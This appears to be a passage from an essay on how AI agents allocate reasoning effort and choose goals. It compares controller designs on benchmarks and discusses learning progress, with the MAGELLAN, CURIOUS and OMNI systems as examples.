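The two controllers had equal allowances, but with GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench the single-call agent stopped after using about 18% of its calls, while the four-stage agent used nearly all of them. Part of the four-stage agent's advantage may therefore come from working longer, but not all of it. With Opus 4.8, the single-call agent roughly doubled its calls as its allowance grew from 400 to 1,200, and gained only 2.6 points.

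Extra deliberation can hurt performance when the budget is small. With 400 calls, the four-stage agent with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% on ProgramBench, while the single-call agent scored 62.7%. Every cycle takes at least four calls before a worker starts, so 25 calls would allow at most five cycles. Horvitz and Breese's model predicts the same pattern, because metareasoning helps only if enough time remains to use its result.

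The controller often judged finished work much more accurately than the workers did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one only 55% of the time, close to chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. On the chess problems in the long-reasoning set, however, the four-stage agent did worse than the simpler one, and some of its records suggest that it dropped correct answers after further reasoning. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the summary and the access to memory all at once, so the results don't show which change helped.

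### Learning progress

Everything that controller proposes serves a problem someone else has set. An agent that chooses its own goals needs some way to compare them before it knows what practice on each will bring. One widely used measure is *learning progress*, the recent change in competence on a goal. If $C_g(t)$ is the agent's success rate on goal $g$ at time $t$, its learning progress over the last $d$ hours of practice is

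$$LP_g(t) = C_g(t) - C_g(t - d).$$

Learning progress can stand in for the marginal return if the next few hours of practice will help about as much as the last few did. Suppose a week of practice raised the woman's score on Portuguese quizzes from 40% to 55% and her score on chess puzzles from 80% to 81%, and left her no better at predicting lottery numbers. Going by learning progress, she should practise Portuguese. If she always practised whatever she was worst at, she would spend every Sunday trying to predict lottery numbers.

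Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding programs for this kind of improvement in 1991. Thirty years later, Alexandr Ten and colleagues tested whether such improvement could explain what people choose to learn. Participants moved freely among four guessing games of different difficulty, one of which was random and therefore impossible to learn. The models that best predicted their choices included both learning progress and current success rate. People used the success rate to avoid games that were too easy. This is reasonable evidence that people respond to their own improvement, though they could have been responding to something else that changes with it. With only four games, they could also track each one separately.

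An agent with thousands of goals cannot easily measure its progress on each one. If its success rate on a goal stays at around 50% and it compares ten attempts now with ten earlier attempts, the difference between the two measured rates will have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With 100 attempts each time, the standard deviation falls to 7 points, but measuring progress once on 20,000 goals would then take four million attempts.

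MAGELLAN, which Loris Gaven and colleagues presented in 2025, reduces this work by generalising between similar goals. The agent is a language model in a simulated world, where it can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and raise animals by feeding them those plants. There are tens of thousands of possible instructions, most of which describe goals the agent cannot achieve. MAGELLAN learns to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of a goal, and measures learning progress by comparing its current prediction with an earlier version's. If the agent gets better at growing one plant, MAGELLAN also raises its estimates for plants the agent has never tried to grow.

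Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with methods that tracked progress on each goal separately or within expert-defined groups. They report that only MAGELLAN let the agent fully master a large set of goals that changed during training. This is a strong result for choosing within a large set, but goals with similar wording tended to be similarly difficult in this environment, which may be less true elsewhere.

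### Goals that improve only after long effort

Learning progress has the same weakness as the myopic policy, which never started on the allotment. If a goal needs 50 hours of practice before the success rate changes, its learning progress is zero for those 50 hours. During that time its record is the same as that of an unlearnable goal, so an agent can't distinguish the two from the record alone.

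Designers usually counter this by making some choices at random. CURIOUS, a system that Cédric Colas and colleagues built in 2019 for a simulated robot arm, does this and also returns to skills when its competence at them falls. Random choice works well for short lists of goals. If an agent spends a fifth of its time on random goals and has ten of them, each gets 2% of the agent's time from random choice, and the slow goal gets its 50 hours after 2,500 hours. With 100 goals, this takes 25,000 hours, or nearly three years without a break. A guaranteed minimum for each goal has the same problem, because the minimum must shrink as the list grows.

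Two other remedies make better use of the time. The agent can measure something that changes earlier than the success rate, such as how many steps of a task it completes before failing. It can also work on one goal for a long stretch before judging it, as Eurisko did with its topics. The first remedy requires knowing what partial success at the goal looks like, and the second requires knowing roughly how long a fair trial should be.

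Learning progress also does not measure what a goal is worth. An agent could keep improving forever at trivial variations of one task, such as counting cars from different windows. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore also uses a language model to select the learnable tasks that a person would find interesting. This filters out many trivial tasks, but it replaces the agent's own standard of worth with one the language model learned from human writing.

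### Points of equal value and lists fixed in advance

Almost all of the tests in this section count every problem's score on one scale, and the results depend on that choice. Suppose the 1% question in the example with nine attempts were worth 50 points and the other two were worth one each. The returns would become $v\,p\,(1-p)^k$, where $v$ is the worth of an answer. The best division would change from 2, 7 and 0 attempts to 1, 0 and 8, so the 30% question would go from getting the most attempts to getting none.

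The designers also decided in advance which problems the system could face. Even MAGELLAN's changing set contains only goals that its designers wrote, whereas the woman took up Portuguese without anyone having listed it as a possible goal. A goal that is new in this way has no record of past attempts by the agent or anyone like it, and Bae's programs gained most from such records.
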